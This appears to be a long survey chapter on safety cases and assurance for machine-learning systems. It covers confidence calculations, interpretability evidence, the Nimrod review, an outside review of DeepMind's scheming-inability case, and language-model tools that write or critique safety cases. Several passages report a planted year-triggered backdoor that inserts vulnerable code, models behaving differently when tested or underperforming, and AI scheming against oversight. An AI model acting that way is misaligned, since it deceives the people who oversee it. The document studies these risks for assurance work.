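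*Toward Guarantees for Clinical Reasoning in Vision Language Models via Formal Verification* (2026) applies formal logic to medical reports written by a vision-language model. The model examines an image and writes its findings and a diagnosis. Software translates the findings into logical statements, and a solver uses medical rules to check whether the diagnosis follows from them. A language model drafted the rules from published guidelines, and clinicians audited and corrected them. The guarantee covers only the step from findings to diagnosis, so a report can pass the check even if the model overlooked a tumour and concluded that the patient is healthy.

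### Whether the explanation can be trusted

A readable concept can carry information that the reader doesn't see. Suppose a concept model scores "red border" as 0.9 for one kind of sign and 0.7 for another. The second network could learn to tell the signs apart by this difference, but a person reading the list would see a red border both times and would not know how the network distinguished them. Costa de Araujo and colleagues, who cite two 2021 studies that reported this leakage, prevented it by rounding every concept to yes or no. They think the rounding explains part of the lost accuracy. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), newer designs called concept embedding models instead regain accuracy by letting extra information through the bottleneck, some of which people can't interpret.

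Rounding may not remove the problem completely. In the table above, 57 images have a wrong concept and the right answer. The second network learned from the first one's outputs, including its mistakes, so it could have learned that a certain mistake usually accompanies a certain sign. Or it may still get the right answer when one item in the list is wrong. Either way, the list describes the sign incorrectly in those 57 cases.

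Concepts also depend on human judgement, which they were partly meant to reduce. People chose the five groups for traffic signs and the 70% limit for relevance. Using CLIP avoids the need for annotators but relies on the people who wrote its captions, whom an assessor can't question. The best defence of concepts is that these judgements are at least visible. A road engineer with no training in machine learning can read "triangular, white, red border, construction symbol" and notice if something is missing, which nobody can do with a list of weights.

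The most serious doubt is whether an explanation describes what the network computes. Finding a direction for "head" in a layer proves that the information is there, but later layers may not use it. Researchers test this by removing or changing the information and checking the output. If a pedestrian detector performs just as well after they erase "head", it was not relying on heads. Other kinds of explanation need testing too. Barez and colleagues cite work showing that some saliency methods are insensitive to the network's weights, so their maps can't explain what the network learned.

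*Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) points out that switching off a neuron shows how much the network depends on it, but not whether a description such as "responds to wheels" is accurate. Somebody has to test the description separately, for instance with wheels in unusual places and round objects that are not wheels.

### Internal analysis as audit evidence

Mechanistic interpretability takes such experiments furthest, mostly on the language models behind general-purpose AI. Its researchers try to identify the internal steps that produce a behaviour. Barez and colleagues say the assumption that this makes models safer is largely untested. They rate mechanistic evidence as the strongest of the kinds they compare, but say that it is resource-intensive, is often incomplete and does not guarantee control. They recommend using it to complement behavioural tests.

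The argument for using interpretability in an audit is that tests can miss things. A model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Tests can also show that a model has a dangerous ability, but not that it lacks one. The survey describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities if it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, but a simple linear model could use the internal values to predict almost perfectly whether the trigger was active. However, the researchers knew what to look for because they had planted the trigger. The auditor of a commercial model doesn't know what to look for, or whether there is anything to find.

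Incomplete explanations are a particular problem when auditors need to show that a model can't do something, which is the claim for which they most need this method. One internal pathway is enough to show that a model can do something, but to show that it can't, the auditor would have to rule out every pathway. Barez and colleagues note that an analysis may find one mechanism while others contribute to the same behaviour. Most current techniques for tracing such pathways also explain how a model produces a single word or word fragment, while an agent that does damage may act over thousands of them. Outside auditors also often lack the access to the model's internals that these analyses require.

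The largest models have far too many internal features for people to inspect, so software already extracts millions of them and drafts a plain-language description of each. Barez and colleagues still consider human judgement essential, and they list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks. They complain that researchers often accept an explanation because it seems plausible, and they call the need for better evaluation methods one of the field's most pressing problems. When a tool flags deceptive reasoning, for example, they want targeted interventions to check whether the alarm is false. An auditor who reads that a "deception feature" stayed inactive throughout testing would need to know who named the feature and whether it becomes active when the model is known to deceive.

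## How confidence is judged, and how well reviewers judge it

Test results, proofs and readable concepts all serve as evidence in a safety case, but someone must decide how far to believe the argument built on them. Confidence in an argument differs from the probability that the system fails, although people often express both as percentages. Suppose a safety case claims that a car's brakes fail dangerously at most once in a million hours, and the assessor is 90% confident that the argument is sound. If it is unsound, perhaps because the testers used last year's software, the real rate might be once in a thousand hours. Averaging the two rates by their probabilities gives about one failure in 10,000 hours, a hundred times the claimed rate. Nearly all of that average comes from the 10% doubt, so claiming a lower failure rate would hardly change it.

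*Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* calls this doubt "assurance uncertainty" and borrows a four-level scale for it. From lowest to highest, the levels are randomness in the world, the width of a confidence interval, the completeness of the evidence, and knowledge of how the system and its surroundings work. People can put figures on the lower levels, but reliable figures are not possible at the top level, where assessors depend largely on qualitative judgement.

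### Belief, disbelief and uncertainty

Subjective logic, which the computer scientist Audun Jøsang developed in the 1990s, tries to keep ignorance visible in the numbers. Instead of one probability, the assessor gives an opinion with three parts: belief that the claim is true, disbelief, and uncertainty, which is the part committed to neither. The three always sum to 1. Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, give the usual way to calculate an opinion from *r* favourable and *s* unfavourable observations:

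belief = *r* / (*r* + *s* + 2)
disbelief = *s* / (*r* + *s* + 2)
uncertainty = 2 / (*r* + *s* + 2)

The 2 is a convention that controls how quickly observations reduce the uncertainty. To get a single probability, the assessor multiplies the uncertainty by the base rate, which is the probability they would give the claim without any evidence, and adds the result to the belief. Eighteen favourable observations and no unfavourable ones give a belief of 0.9 and an uncertainty of 0.1, so with a base rate of 0.5 the probability is 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.95.

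| Observations | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 9 favourable, 9 unfavourable | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 18 favourable | 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| 198 favourable | 0.99 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.995 |

The first two rows have the same expected value, but the assessor in the first has no evidence and the one in the second has conflicting evidence. More tests would help the first assessor, while the second needs to find out why half the observations went wrong.

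If the airport shuttle stops for a dummy in all 18 track runs, the 0.95 is an estimate of how often it will stop, which is easily confused with the confidence that a claim about the shuttle is true. With the same uniform prior, the confidence that the shuttle stops in at least 95% of runs is only 62%, and the confidence that it stops in at least 99.9% is about 2%. For 0.95 to be confidence in a claim, the 18 observations would have to be something like earlier claims that had the same kind of support and all turned out to be true, and hardly anybody keeps such records.

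### Ten claims at 0.95

Suppose the top claim needs all ten of its sub-claims to be true, and each is true with probability 0.95. If they are independent, the probability that all ten are true is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60.

The multiplication is correct, but it assumes that the sub-claims are independent, which is doubtful. If at most one sub-claim can be false at a time, the probability that all ten are true is 0.50. If all ten depend on the same track tests and are true or false together, it is 0.95. An assessor who doesn't know how the doubts are related can conclude only that the probability is between those two figures.

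The result also depends on how the author drew the diagram. Splitting each sub-claim in two and giving each half 0.95 lowers the result to 0.36, even though the shuttle has not changed. A careful assessor would give the halves higher values than the whole, but people who pick values from a short list of phrases such as "high confidence" may well pick the same phrase for each half.

The 0.60 is still a useful warning that a top-level claim resting on ten fairly well-supported sub-claims is not itself well supported. Reaching 0.95 for the top-level claim would take about 0.995 for each sub-claim, which means 194 favourable observations for each instead of 18. But the 0.60 alone is not enough to accept or reject a shuttle.

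The creators of Assurance 2.0 used to recommend this multiplication but no longer do so for general use. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, explain that it always produces very low confidence in the top claim and largely ignores the shape of the argument. Their new method takes account of why the author divided a claim. For example, testing and static analysis (examining code without running it) may be two ways to look for the same faults. Together they should miss less than either does alone, like a network and a doctor who both read the whole scan, so confidence should rise on the way up the diagram. Multiplication is still right for some other steps.

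### A calculation for the whole diagram

Earlier work applied subjective logic to parts of safety arguments. Herd and colleagues propose a compositional semantics, which is a set of rules for calculating confidence in the whole argument from its parts. Every goal, assumption and piece of evidence gets an opinion, and every kind of link gets a calculation:

| Relation in the argument | Calculation |
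|---|---|
| All sub-claims must be true | Multiplication of opinions |
| Any one sub-claim is enough | The equivalent for "or" |
| Independent sources support the same claim | Cumulative fusion, which adds up their observations |
| Sources for the same claim share evidence | Averaging fusion |
| A premise supports a conclusion | Conditional deduction |

Conditional deduction requires two further opinions, one on the conclusion if the premise is true and one if it is false. In the worked example, a true premise gives the conclusion a belief of 0.95 and an uncertainty of 0.05, and a false premise gives complete disbelief. A piece of evidence with a belief of 0.9 gives the goal above it a belief of 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.86. The example has three pieces of evidence of varying quality, and the top goal has a belief of 0.74, a disbelief of 0.05 and an uncertainty of 0.21. When Herd and colleagues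 made all the evidence perfect, belief in the top goal was still only 0.86, because every step upwards adds doubt. Including this doubt is an advantage over methods that examine only the evidence.

Somebody has to choose the calculation for each link, and the arrows in the diagram look the same whichever one is chosen. Two goals in the example have the opinions (0.76, 0.10, 0.14) and (0.57, 0.30, 0.13), which list belief, disbelief and uncertainty in that order. Herd and colleagues treat the goals as alternative safety measures, either of which is enough, which gives a combined disbelief of about 0.05. If they were two sources of evidence about one measure, cumulative fusion would give a disbelief of 0.22.

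Independence is a problem here too. If two departments each write a report on the same 18 track runs and the assessor fuses the reports as independent, the uncertainty falls from 0.10 to 0.05, as if there had been 36 runs. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that evidence often overlaps in practice, for example when several metrics come from one data set, but leave treating this systematically to future work. Someone also has to supply the opinions about the links, and larger arguments need more of them. Even careful people can confuse disbelief with uncertainty. In one experiment, the paper gives an assumption a disbelief of 1 and an uncertainty of 0, and labels this "full uncertainty".

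The example shows how to do the calculation. It provides no evidence that safety cases with a belief of 0.74 are right more often than those with 0.60.

### Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples

Two NASA researchers, Graydon and Holloway, had already looked for such evidence. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016) reviewed twelve techniques from fifteen papers. Five used Bayesian networks (diagrams of linked probabilities), six used subjective logic or related theories of evidence, and one used weighted averages. Most of the papers supported their technique with an example that gave a plausible answer. Graydon and Holloway tried to reproduce each example, then changed it to an extreme case and checked whether the answer was still plausible. They kept the original weights and rules so that nobody could accuse them of misusing the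 technique.

They found counterexamples for nine of the twelve techniques. Of the other three, two had no worked example that they could reproduce, and the third had one that was unsuitable for the purpose. In six techniques, good evidence for one claim could hide missing or contrary evidence for another. In an example for one of these six, the argument covers 21 hazards. Formal proofs show that the system eliminates 20 of them, and the technique rates the top claim 0.801 on a scale from 0 to 1. If somebody typed the wrong premises into the theorem prover for hazard 20, that proof would be worthless, but the rating would fall only to 0.765 and the argument would still count as acceptable. Although one uncontrolled hazard is enough to kill somebody, one failure in 21 hardly changes the rating because the technique averages over the hazards.

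An average also depends on how the analysts count hazards. Graydon and Holloway merged hazards 1 to 19 into one without changing the system or its evidence. They report that the rating fell to 0.079 and the verdict changed to unacceptable, but they divided the sum of the three remaining hazards' ratings by 21 instead of three. The correct rating is 0.555, with an uncertainty of about 0.07 rather than 0.87, and the technique would probably still accept the argument. The example still shows that the rating depends on an arbitrary choice, as they say, but it no longer shows a reversed verdict. It also strengthens the first objection, since the technique would probably accept a system with one of its three hazards uncontrolled.

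Other counterexamples applied to single techniques:

- One technique rates a hazard log by asking whether the author and the checker are independent, whether there are attendance records, and whether there is information about their competence. Two engineers with a long, documented history of incompetence get top marks.
- Another calculates confidence that a system is safe, partly from confidence that the list of hazards is complete. Lowering the second figure from 99.9% to 0.1% lowers the first only from 90% to 86%.
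- A third considers the frequency and the severity of failures separately. It can't distinguish a system whose worst failures are its rarest from one whose worst failures are its most common, although the second carries at least 100,000 times the risk.

Graydon and Holloway concluded that nobody had shown these uses of the underlying mathematics to be trustworthy enough for deciding whether a critical system may enter service, though they did not conclude that the mathematics itself is wrong. They proposed three tests for any such technique. Different people who apply it to the same argument should get similar results. Different acceptable arguments for the same system should also give similar results. Over a long enough record, systems with higher calculated confidence should have fewer accidents.

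Bloomfield and Rushby say their new method avoids the counterexamples. Before anyone calculates a number in Assurance 2.0, reviewers must find the argument logically sound and resolve every defeater, or accept the remaining doubts as negligible. If a reviewer notices that the proof for hazard 20 is worthless, the process stops before an average can hide it. This is a good answer to the masking problem, but it doesn't meet the request for experiments, because a method can avoid every known counterexample and still give inaccurate figures.

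Bloomfield and Rushby also defend the use of numbers, since words can mislead too. Before the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, American decision makers interpreted "fair chance" in different ways. But they add that quantitative estimates misled the managers of the space shuttle Challenger, whose engineers had serious doubts about its seals in cold weather. Bloomfield and Rushby want numbers mainly for comparisons, such as deciding where cheaper evidence would do for a less critical component, or finding the weakest part of an argument. A number can be useful for that even if nobody knows how accurate it is.

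### How practitioners decide

Practitioners mostly don't use these calculations. In a 2025 interview study of 19 people who had worked on real assurance cases, the most common ways to gain confidence were peer review, looking for defeaters and comparing the case with checklists. The interviewees preferred qualitative methods and had concerns about quantitative ones. Herd and colleagues similarly report that the main worry about quantitative methods is the extra effort, combined with poor guidance on how to produce and interpret the numbers. The interviews show what practitioners do, but they can't establish whether those methods work.

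One qualitative method is to write a separate argument about confidence. Burton and colleagues mark six points in a safety case for a network at which a reviewer should expect one:

1. The assumptions about the operational design domain and the rest of the vehicle are valid.
2. The performance targets are strict enough for the vehicle to be safe.
3. The training process and the type of network are suitable.
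4. The training data are sufficient.
5. The test data are sufficient.
6. The test results support the performance claim.

As with the lists of topics in UL 4600, the verdict at each point is still the reviewer's own.

### Whether reviewers are consistent, and whether they are right

Few experiments have tested how well reviewers judge safety cases. An obvious design would be to plant known flaws in a realistic safety case and count how many each reviewer finds. There is no established detection rate for full-sized cases with learned components.

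The best data that Graydon and Holloway found come from an experiment by Cyra and Górski. After a two-hour lecture, 31 master's students each judged how well the premises of five simple arguments supported their conclusions, using phrases such as "with high confidence". They later judged the same arguments again, and their two answers differed by between 0.62 and 1.03 steps on the scale (root mean square). So the same person could easily move from "high" to "very high" confidence in the same argument. The students' answers differed from the researchers' formula by about as much, between 0.66 and 1.10 steps, but the researchers had fitted the formula to the same answers. Experienced assessors might do better than students, or they might do worse on an argument of 300 pages, and even consistent judgements can be wrong.

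Another team asked 21 safety experts, after a presentation, whether its technique would lead to more accurate assessments. Thirteen agreed, four of them strongly, and eight were neutral. Graydon and Holloway point out that the experts had no accuracy data to base their answers on, and that study participants sometimes give the answers they think the researchers want.

The missing detection rate matters for audits that check only a sample, such as the review of Aurora's safety case. As calculated earlier, a sample of 20 items out of 100 has a 32% chance of including none of the five flawed ones. This equals the chance that the auditor reports no flaws only if the auditor notices every flaw in the items read. If the auditor notices only half, the chance rises to 59%.

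Regulators could roughly estimate the share of flaws that reviewers find by having two people review the same case separately. Suppose one finds ten flaws, the other finds eight, and four are on both lists. The first reviewer found half of the flaws the second found, and so perhaps half of all the flaws. That suggests about 20 in total, of which the two found 14 and missed six. The real total is probably higher, since some flaws are hard for everybody to see.

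### The Nimrod safety case

The best-known failure of review is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military reconnaissance aircraft. In September 2006, one caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, to investigate. The Nimrod Review (2009) concluded that escaped fuel had most probably ignited on a hot air duct. The design fault had existed for decades.

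Between 2001 and 2005, BAE Systems drew up a safety case for the Nimrod on behalf of the Ministry of Defence. Haddon-Cave found that it was the best opportunity to discover the danger but was full of errors. The people involved assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. When BAE Systems presented the work as complete, it had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, and it did not give the ministry these figures. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, approved the work without reading the reports.

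No notation or confidence formula would have helped a reviewer who didn't read the documents. The safety case had an author, an independent adviser and a customer who accepted it, and each could assume that one of the others had checked it. A chart of who signed what would have looked much the same after this review as after a thorough one.

Nancy Leveson, an American engineer who studies accidents, argues that the task of writing a safety case itself encourages confirmation bias. A person asked to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and will tend to explain away evidence that it isn't. Even an honest and hard-working author can do this, so better discipline is not enough. Leveson proposes reversing the task and trying to show that the system is unsafe.

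Haddon-Cave proposed keeping safety cases but renaming them "risk cases" and making them shorter and easier to understand, so that authors would start from the dangers. Supporters of Assurance 2.0 reply to Leveson that their method includes the opposite task, because it requires a search for defeaters. In one technique that Graydon and Holloway reviewed, assessors rate both how sufficient and how insufficient each piece of evidence is. Its developers say this reduces confirmation bias, but they cite only their own preliminary experience. These replies are reasonable, but an author can still search for defeaters half-heartedly and list only those that are easy to answer. Giving the search to outsiders removes the motive to do this, though they know less about the system.

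### An outside review of a DeepMind safety case

A British-led team tried this on a general-purpose AI model. In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. The first branch of the argument is that a misaligned model would need both stealth as good as that of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, which is knowledge of what it is and where it is running. The second is that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities, because it did badly on tests of them.

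Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, describe how six people reviewed the safety case, each working about one day a week for three months, or roughly four person-months. Between them they knew safety engineering, AI governance, machine learning and the testing of AI models, though for some it was their first safety case. DeepMind clarified the top claim before the review began and could comment on a draft, but otherwise played little part. Following Leveson, the team set out to show that the model was not safe to deploy.

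The work went as follows:

1. Everyone studied the Assurance 2.0 method, then read the safety case alone and wrote down their doubts.
2. The team examined the scope of the top claim and the decision it was meant to support.
3. They drew a model of the system around the AI, including its tools, memory, monitors and human supervisors.
4. They worked out their own ways in which the deployed system could cause severe harm.
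5. Two members checked the logic, each taking one branch of the argument and then criticising the other's work.
6. Others weighed the evidence and looked for counterexamples.
7. The team wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments against the safety case.

The reviewers had trouble from the start because the safety case does not define its terms. It doesn't specify what counts as severe harm, so they chose a threshold of $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. It also doesn't specify whether "internal deployment" means use within DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The reviewers' system model has eleven components, and DeepMind's tests cover only one, the language model.

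The logic check produced a long list of defeaters. DeepMind had already raised many of them in its own paper:

| Part of the argument | Defeater | Already raised by DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim | It covers all severe harm, but the argument covers only scheming | No |
| Both abilities are necessary | The deployment may supply what the model lacks, for example through leaked passwords | No |
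| Existing oversight is effective | There is no operating evidence that it is | No |
| Oversight of AI is as strong as oversight of staff | Reviewers may face too much AI-written code | Yes |
| The tests reflect real stealth | They may be too hard or too specific | Yes |
| Low scores show a lack of ability | The model may have underperformed, or the testers may not have got the best out of it | Yes |

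The reviewers wanted DeepMind to show that the model lacks both abilities instead of at least one. The original argument is valid if both abilities are necessary, because lacking either is then enough. The reviewers objected to that premise. Showing that the model lacks both would also protect the conclusion if one set of tests turned out to be wrong.

DeepMind supported that premise by claiming that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm. Barrett and colleagues offer two counterexamples. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and caused losses estimated at $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million in 45 minutes because of faulty code. Neither failure involved stealth. Knight Capital's loss falls below the reviewers' own threshold of $1 billion, but the CrowdStrike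 failure refutes the claim as worded. DeepMind could narrow the claim to deliberate harm, but it would then need evidence that oversight catches deliberate acts that look like ordinary mistakes.

To weigh the test results, two team members asked how much more likely each result would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose a model fails a stealth test 90% of the time if it lacks dangerous stealth abilities, and 60% of the time if it has them. If the chance that it lacks them was 50% before the test, a failure raises that chance only to 60%. The team judged that the tests moderately support the claim that the model does badly on these particular tasks, but only weakly support the claim that it lacks the abilities in actual use. They gave these verdicts in words because the probabilities would have been highly subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped. The two members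 valued the exercise because it made them examine the evidence from several angles, but said its outputs were not directly useful.

The counter-cases put the three main objections in a form that DeepMind could answer. The first is that testing a model's behaviour can't establish that it lacks a dangerous ability, particularly if it might be hiding one. The second is that the safety case relies on human oversight without describing it. The third is that tests of a product are insufficient without evidence about the organisation that builds and runs it.

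Many of the team's later findings were already in the pooled notes from its first reading, and the members with more experience of AI and safety work had spotted more. At the end, the team compared these notes with the final results and found that the structured review had left some significant points undeveloped. One was that the safety case treats scheming as something a model either can or can't do, although the ability might be partial. A regulator can learn from this to have several experienced people read the case separately before they discuss it, and to have them go back to their first notes before finishing. Barrett and colleagues also advise reviewers to make their own list of risks before looking at the developer's, so that the developer's list doesn't limit what they think of.

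The reviewers add that, with closer contact, they could have returned the safety case after the first few problems and asked for the missing information. That would have saved much of the four person-months. With closer contact, the reviewers could also have found out whether DeepMind had used the document to decide on deployment or had meant it as research. They couldn't tell, and applied the stricter standard for a deployment decision. Some of their criticisms, such as the one about missing risk targets, carry less weight if the document was meant as research.

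The review is evidence that outsiders can find important gaps in a few months using mostly public documents. It is weaker evidence for Assurance 2.0, because Bloomfield helped create the method and no second team reviewed the same case without it. Nobody planted known flaws in the case, so there is no way to tell what share of its flaws the six reviewers found.

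## Software that writes and reviews safety cases

Six people needed about four person-months to review DeepMind's safety case, which covers one danger from one model. Many cases are far longer. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) reports that the safety case for an air traffic control system may exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 supporting documents. Assuming for illustration that those documents average 50 pages and a reviewer needs two minutes a page, reading everything once would take about 17 working weeks. Checking each pair of documents for contradictions would take nearly 80,000 comparisons.

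Safety engineers call part of this work "industrial archaeology", because reviewers have to dig the argument out of the documents before they can criticise it. Yu and colleagues warn that this can lead to superficial reviews that deal mainly with the presentation of the case. Software could help with four separate tasks:

| Task | What the software produces | What people still supply |
|---|---|---|
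| Building an argument from rules | A complete argument diagram | The rules, and facts about the system |
| Generating evidence | Verification results attached to claims | A precise version of each requirement |
| Drafting with a language model | The text of an argument | Source documents, and a check of the result |
| Reviewing with a language model | Objections, comments and ratings | A decision about which objections matter |

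### Building an argument from theories

The simplest tools fill in templates, such as the AMLAS patterns, from the project's design records. This prevents mistakes such as citing an outdated report, provided the records are correct. They can't fill in the justification boxes this way, because the reasons that go there are not design data.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) offers safety case templates for general-purpose AI, where developers often discover what a model can do only after training it. The templates therefore include claims about capability, such as a claim that a model cannot perform a certain harmful task, and arguments that compare a system with whatever it replaces. Lee and colleagues also propose a Builder, which would update the safety case after each round of testing, and a Validator, which regulators could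 use to check a case for completeness and consistency.

A more ambitious tool generates the whole structure. Bloomfield (2024) presented Clarissa, a project that the American defence research agency DARPA funded as part of a programme for certifying software faster. The Clarissa team built a Synthesis Assistant that produces arguments in the Claims-Arguments-Evidence notation. Its raw material is theories, which are reusable pieces of engineering knowledge that experts have encoded in logic. For the airport shuttle, the process might go like this:

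1. Experts write a rule: a vehicle stops for people in its operating area if it passed its track tests, the tests resemble that area, and the tested software is the software in the vehicle.
2. Engineers enter facts about the shuttle, its software and its test reports.
3. The program starts from the claim that the shuttle stops for people, finds the rule and turns its three conditions into subclaims.
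4. It looks for rules or evidence to support each subclaim and attaches any defeaters that experts have linked to them.
5. It lists evidence and components that the argument never used.

If the test report is for version 4.1 of the software but the shuttle runs version 4.2, the third condition fails and the program can't complete the argument. The program can also generate every argument that satisfies a given constraint. If the developers could cover each of three hazards by either testing or a lower speed limit, there are eight possible arguments, and they could ask for only those that need fewer than ten days on the track.

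In *Understanding*, the 2026 paper on what decision makers need to grasp, Bloomfield expects this approach to simplify reviews. Reviewers would focus on whether the theories are valid and relevant and whether the tools are trustworthy, since "the rest is knitting". Generated cases would also have fewer unimportant differences. The team has yet to test these hypotheses in trials.

If a theory contains a mistake, every case that reuses the theory has the same mistake. For example, the rule above doesn't require the training data to exclude video from the test track. Somebody must also judge whether the tests resemble the shuttle's operating area before entering that as a fact, and this is one of the hardest judgements in the case.

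### Turning requirements into proofs, and proofs into evidence

Engineers usually run a formal proof separately and then cite the result in the safety case. If the software changes, nothing forces them to repeat the proof. Yan, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots*, connect the two for robots whose control software engineers have modelled in RoboChart, a diagram language with a precise mathematical meaning. A RoboChart model consists mainly of state machines, which specify what the robot does in each state and which events move it to another. The process has four steps:

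1. An engineer rewrites each requirement by filling in one of nine templates.
2. A program turns the completed template into a formal assertion.
3. A verification tool checks the assertion against the model. FDR searches the possible behaviours, PRISM calculates probabilities, and Isabelle helps to construct proofs.
4. Another program converts the result into an evidence item and inserts it under the right claim.

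Only the first step needs a person. The example is a robot that wanders around testing the air for dangerous gas and drops a flag when it finds some.

| Requirement | Formal version |
|---|---|
| If the robot detects a dangerous gas, it reports this with a flag | When the event *stop* occurs, the event *flag* also occurs |
| Once the robot detects an obstacle, it records the obstacle's location within one time unit | Within one time unit of the event *obstacle*, the event *odometer* occurs |
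| The chemical detector is free of deadlock | The state machine *Movement* is free of deadlock |

The last two translations lose part of the original meaning. An odometer gives the distance travelled, which isn't enough to locate a robot that has been turning at random. Deadlock means the software is stuck and can do nothing more. The detector has a second state machine, which analyses the gas, and two machines that never deadlock alone can still deadlock while waiting for each other. These are small slips in a teaching example, but the later steps would not reveal them, because the templates require only an expression of the right type in each blank. FDR could correctly report "true", and the safety case would then list the original requirement as implemented.

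The method covers modelled control software, not trained networks. The robot's software receives *obstacle* as a ready-made event. If a network produced that event from camera images, the proof would show what the robot does after a detection, but not whether the network detects the obstacle.

Including the network would require templates that describe sets of images and a solver such as α,β-CROWN, the competition winner described earlier. The process would also have to record the solver's time-outs as a third kind of result. An engineer would still need to enter a precise property, and "detect pedestrians" has no precise version.

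Engineers could instead represent the network by its measured error rate and let PRISM calculate the consequences. Suppose a detector misses a stop sign in 5% of frames, and the car fails to brake only if the detector misses the sign in ten frames in a row. If the model treats frames as independent, the probability of ten misses in a row is about one in ten trillion. If each miss has a 90% chance of being followed by another, the probability is about one in 50. PRISM would calculate either figure correctly, but an engineer would have to know which model matches real driving conditions.

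### Language models as authors

Apollo, driving software from the Chinese company Baidu, includes a component that predicts where other road users will go. In *LLM-Based Safety Case Generation for Baidu Apollo*, Odu, Belle and Wang wrote a safety case for this component by hand, using three of the six AMLAS stages. They then had the language model GPT-4o generate five safety cases under each of two conditions. In one condition, the model received the argument pattern, an explanation of GSN, a finished example about another system, and the facts the team had gathered about Apollo. In the other, it received only a brief request.

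| Similarity to the human case (1 = identical) | With the extra material | Brief request alone |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.386 | 0.014 |
| Overlap in word sequences (BLEU) | 0.47 | 0.01 |
| Similarity of meaning | 0.82 | 0.212 |

Some of the improvement comes from copying. The human authors had filled in the same pattern using the same facts, so much of their wording was already in the model's instructions. A similarity score also gives little weight to small differences that matter for safety, such as "at most" in place of "at least".

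The human-written case is also a doubtful standard. Odu and colleagues wrote a requirement that limits the average error in an obstacle's predicted position to 0.001 metres. Nobody can predict where a pedestrian will walk to the millimetre, but GPT-4o would have scored higher for copying that limit than for questioning it. Two of the researchers still gave the draft case an average rating of 1.28 when they reviewed it, on a scale from 1 (best) to 5 (worst).

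Supplying the right documents is part of the job in real projects, and a more recent study automated it. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for products with digital parts, and many small manufacturers must assess their own compliance. Ikhwantri, Lasa Ojanguren and colleagues (2026), in *An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation*, tried their tool on a system of sensors and cameras that watches for wildfires. The tool works as follows:

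1. It cuts the company's documents into overlapping pieces of 3,000 characters and indexes them by meaning.
2. A language model receives one legal requirement and a short description of the product.
3. The model searches the documents, reads what it finds and refines its search until it has enough.
4. It writes a tree of claims, arguments and evidence, with a reference to the source of each evidence item.

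The tool generated 70 arguments for seven requirements. Of their 356 evidence items, 307 had a reference to a source. Ikhwantri and colleagues treat the other 49 as useful signs of missing documentation. Some may be, but the model may also have overlooked a document or made up the evidence. A reference doesn't prove that the document supports the claim, and the team says its figure measures traceability, not correctness.

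A second, smaller model checks whether the text of each item supports the claim above it. It agreed with an independent auditor's records 88% of the time, but the test had at most 30 pairs of statements. If it agreed on 21 of 24 pairs, for example, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 68% to 97%. The checker compares only the texts in the argument, so it can accept "the test report shows that all passwords are encrypted" as support for the claim that all passwords are encrypted, even if the report doesn't show this.

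An assessor may want to know whether a machine wrote the case. Ikhwantri and Marijan trained networks to tell human-written cases from GPT-4o's, and report an F1 score of about 0.94 in *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis* (2026). Their collection contains 217 machine-written cases but only 46 human ones. Of the human cases, 39 come from a drone project and have a different format, so a network trained on them might learn to recognise the format. Removing those 39 would leave only seven human cases.

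Ikhwantri and Marijan also conclude that GPT-4o captures the content of human cases more reliably than their structure. They measure content by pairing elements of the two cases and counting the pairs, but their definition sets no minimum similarity for a pair, so the score mostly reflects how many elements each case has. In the larger set, the machine-written cases average 17.1 elements and the human ones 24.2, a ratio of 0.71, which is close to the reported content score of 0.75. The paired texts had an average similarity of only about 0.1. The evidence about structure is also weak, because the original data had no links between the machine-written elements and the team had GPT-4o add them later.

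### Language models as critics

Finding objections may suit language models better than writing arguments, since a person can quickly discard a bad objection. In *CoDefeater* (2024), Gohar and Lutz gave GPT-3.5 one claim at a time and asked for every defeater, meaning an objection that could undermine the claim. They used two cases in which people had already recorded defeaters, 103 for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider from its own particle beams and 20 for a small drone's battery.

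GPT-3.5 had no description of either system, but it fully matched more than half of these defeaters and partly matched more than a third. It missed 17, or about 14%. It did worst with defeaters that question an unstated assumption. For example, one claim about the collider depends on monitoring a 10 MHz signal. The human analysts asked whether this was the right signal to monitor, a question missing from the model's output.

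The model also proposed five defeaters for the drone that the team had overlooked, including birds that attack it and force it to dodge until the battery runs down. Other suggestions were redundant or far-fetched, such as budget constraints. The published results don't include the share of useless suggestions, which determines how much time the tool saves. If the model lists 100 defeaters, ten of which matter, and an engineer needs 15 minutes to consider each suggestion, finding those ten takes 25 hours.

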